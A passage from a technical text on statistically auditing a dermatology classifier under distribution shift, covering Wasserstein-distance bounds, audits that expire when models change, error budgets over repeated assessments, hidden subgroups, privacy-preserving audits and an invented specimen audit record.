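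$$W_1(P,Q)\le W_1(P_n,Q_m)+D(u_n+u_m),\qquad u_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\frac{\pi^2}{6}(\log_2 n)^2\right)+\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The proof divides the possible sample sizes into blocks, each ending at twice its starting size. It gives each block a share of δ and uses one inequality for every size in it. The limit contains no unknown constants and does not depend on the number of features, but it is looser than a limit for one fixed size. With 2,000 photographs in each sample, the margin is 0.134 instead of 0.039, and the limit is 0.184.

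This method requires both distributions to stay fixed. It suits an auditor who draws photographs from a closed four-week archive and stops when the limit is low enough. Weekly monitoring of changing inputs violates the requirement, because the growing sample mixes old weeks with new ones.

Balachandran tested sequential confidence intervals for the difference in error between two models. Under sudden bursts of drift, intervals built from all past data missed their moving target 15.6% of the time, although the nominal rate was 5%. Using only a sliding window of recent data lowered the miss rate to 6.5%.

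### Model updates and expired evidence

Updating the model can invalidate the reported values even if the photographs have not changed. If the provider retrains only the last layer, W1 between the features stays the same, but the scores, the threshold and κ all change. If the provider retrains the network that computes the features, the auditor has to measure W1 again too.

The hospital may not notice an update if another company runs the model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a fairness audit of language models offered as online services. The models decided whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, two of the four models audited in September 2025 had been retired and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but a joint test of nine measured effects showed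 that its behaviour had changed.

The evidence for this change is limited. No single effect differed reliably after correction for multiple tests at the level of founder names, and the study could not tell whether the company had changed the model or only how it ran the model. The companies' documents provide clearer evidence that an audit can expire with little warning. Their stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, the company had promised six months' notice and gave three.

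Facchini recommends recording which version answered each request and repeating the audit after a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed version code. Version codes may not be enough, because one model's results changed within five weeks although its code did not. The study repeated the test only once per model, however, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the change. A hospital that uses an outside service can also send it the same hundred reference photographs every day. If the photographs' features change by more than they normally vary, the service has changed.

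deVadoss would give every claim an expiry date and tie it to a digital fingerprint of the exact system, so that any change to the system invalidates the claim. The claim also names a fallback, such as diagnosis by doctors alone, for use when the claim expires or a monitor raises an alarm. The decision to fall back should take its cost into account. If the classifier fails in 20% of cases and doctors alone fail in 1%, falling back is worthwhile only if its cost per case is less than 19% of the harm from one failure. A regulator who counts only failures would always prefer the fallback.

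Each new assessment also uses up some of the error budget. In deVadoss's simulation of 24 assessments, some versions of the system had a failure rate exactly at the limit and should not have passed. When every assessment was allowed a 5% chance of error, at least one such version passed in 23% of runs. Halving the allowance each time reduced this to 1%, but only 21% of the acceptable versions passed. Balachandran's schedule reduces the allowance more slowly. With a total budget of 5%, the 24th assessment is allowed an error probability of about one in 19,000, compared with one in 336 million under halving.

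### Groups hidden by the overall figure

A small group of patients barely affects W1, and an overall bound on miscoverage can also hide high miscoverage in that group. With a bound of 15%, the prediction sets could miss every diagnosis in a group that makes up 10% of patients.

The auditor could measure a separate distance for each group and divide the error probability among the groups. With ten groups of 200 photographs in each sample, the margin for each group would be 0.163, which is larger than the limit for all patients together.

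Labelled audits have the same problem unless the auditor samples small groups separately. deVadoss gives an example in which 1% of cases have a failure rate of 15% and the rest have a rate of 2%. An audit of 400 random cases has an 85% chance of certifying the system's failure rate as below 5%, and an audit of 1,600 almost always does so. The auditor needs 312 cases from the small group to have an 80% chance of certifying it separately if its true failure rate is 2%. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 31,200 cases. If the hospital can identify the group in advance, the auditor can draw the 312 cases directly. The auditor has to fix the list of groups before seeing the results, because a provider could otherwise choose groups that look good.

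### When the auditor may not see the photographs

Privacy rules can prevent an auditor from copying patients' photographs. Mukundan and colleagues note that European data protection law includes data minimisation, which limits personal data to what a purpose requires. Sending feature vectors instead may not solve this, because a vector linked to a patient can still be personal data.

The hospital can instead run the auditor's code on its own computers. It first gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of the complete file list, so that it cannot remove difficult photographs later. The auditor then supplies the random numbers for the draw, and the hospital returns the distance, the sample sizes and the number of photographs in each group. The auditor still has to trust that the hospital listed every photograph and ran the code correctly, or send someone to watch.

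If the hospital deletes photographs after 30 days, the auditor has to redraw the sample before then. After that, the auditor can check the provider's arithmetic but not the sample.

### A specimen record

The record below is invented and continues the running example. It assumes the auditor could redraw the sample and confirm κ from the network's weights.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under audit | W1 is 0.05, so miscoverage stays below 15% |
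| System | Classifier version 3.2, with fingerprints of the weights and threshold |
| Deployment population | All photographs that reached the classifier in four weeks, before filtering |
| Samples | 2,000 labelled validation and 2,000 unlabelled deployment photographs, one per patient; the auditor's redraw gave a distance of 0.052 |
| Choices fixed in advance | Inputs to the last layer, diameter 1, Euclidean norm, exact W1; the plan predates the deployment sample |
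| Measured distance | 0.050; shuffled data averaged 0.042, with a maximum of 0.046 |
| 95% upper limit | 0.089, for one planned comparison |
| Lipschitz constant κ | 4, confirmed from the weights |
| Density limit C | 1.5, from a smoothed curve of validation scores; not refuted, not proved |
| Label assumption | Unchanged diagnoses and shares, with movement within diagnoses no larger than W1; no evidence supplied |
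| Resulting bound | Gap of up to 103 percentage points; vacuous |
| Groups | No separate results; four validation patients have the darkest skin type |
| Expiry | After four more weeks, or on any change of model, camera, lamp or filter |
| Finding | **Shift measured, miscoverage not bounded** |

The classifier's miscoverage may still be 10%, so the finding does not mean that it performs badly. The bound is vacuous even if the label assumption holds, so evidence for that assumption would not justify the claim of 15%.

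Mukundan and colleagues list what an institution can do when the evidence does not support a claim: permit a narrower use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions that relied on it. They also suggest asking whether an action would be justified across the whole range of values consistent with the evidence, which here is 0% to 100% miscoverage. The hospital could justify using the classifier as a second opinion if doctors first examine every photograph and never drop a diagnosis because the classifier left it out. It could not justify using the classifier to send patients home without a labelled audit of about 280 randomly chosen photographs and a separate check of how often the sets miss malignant lesions.
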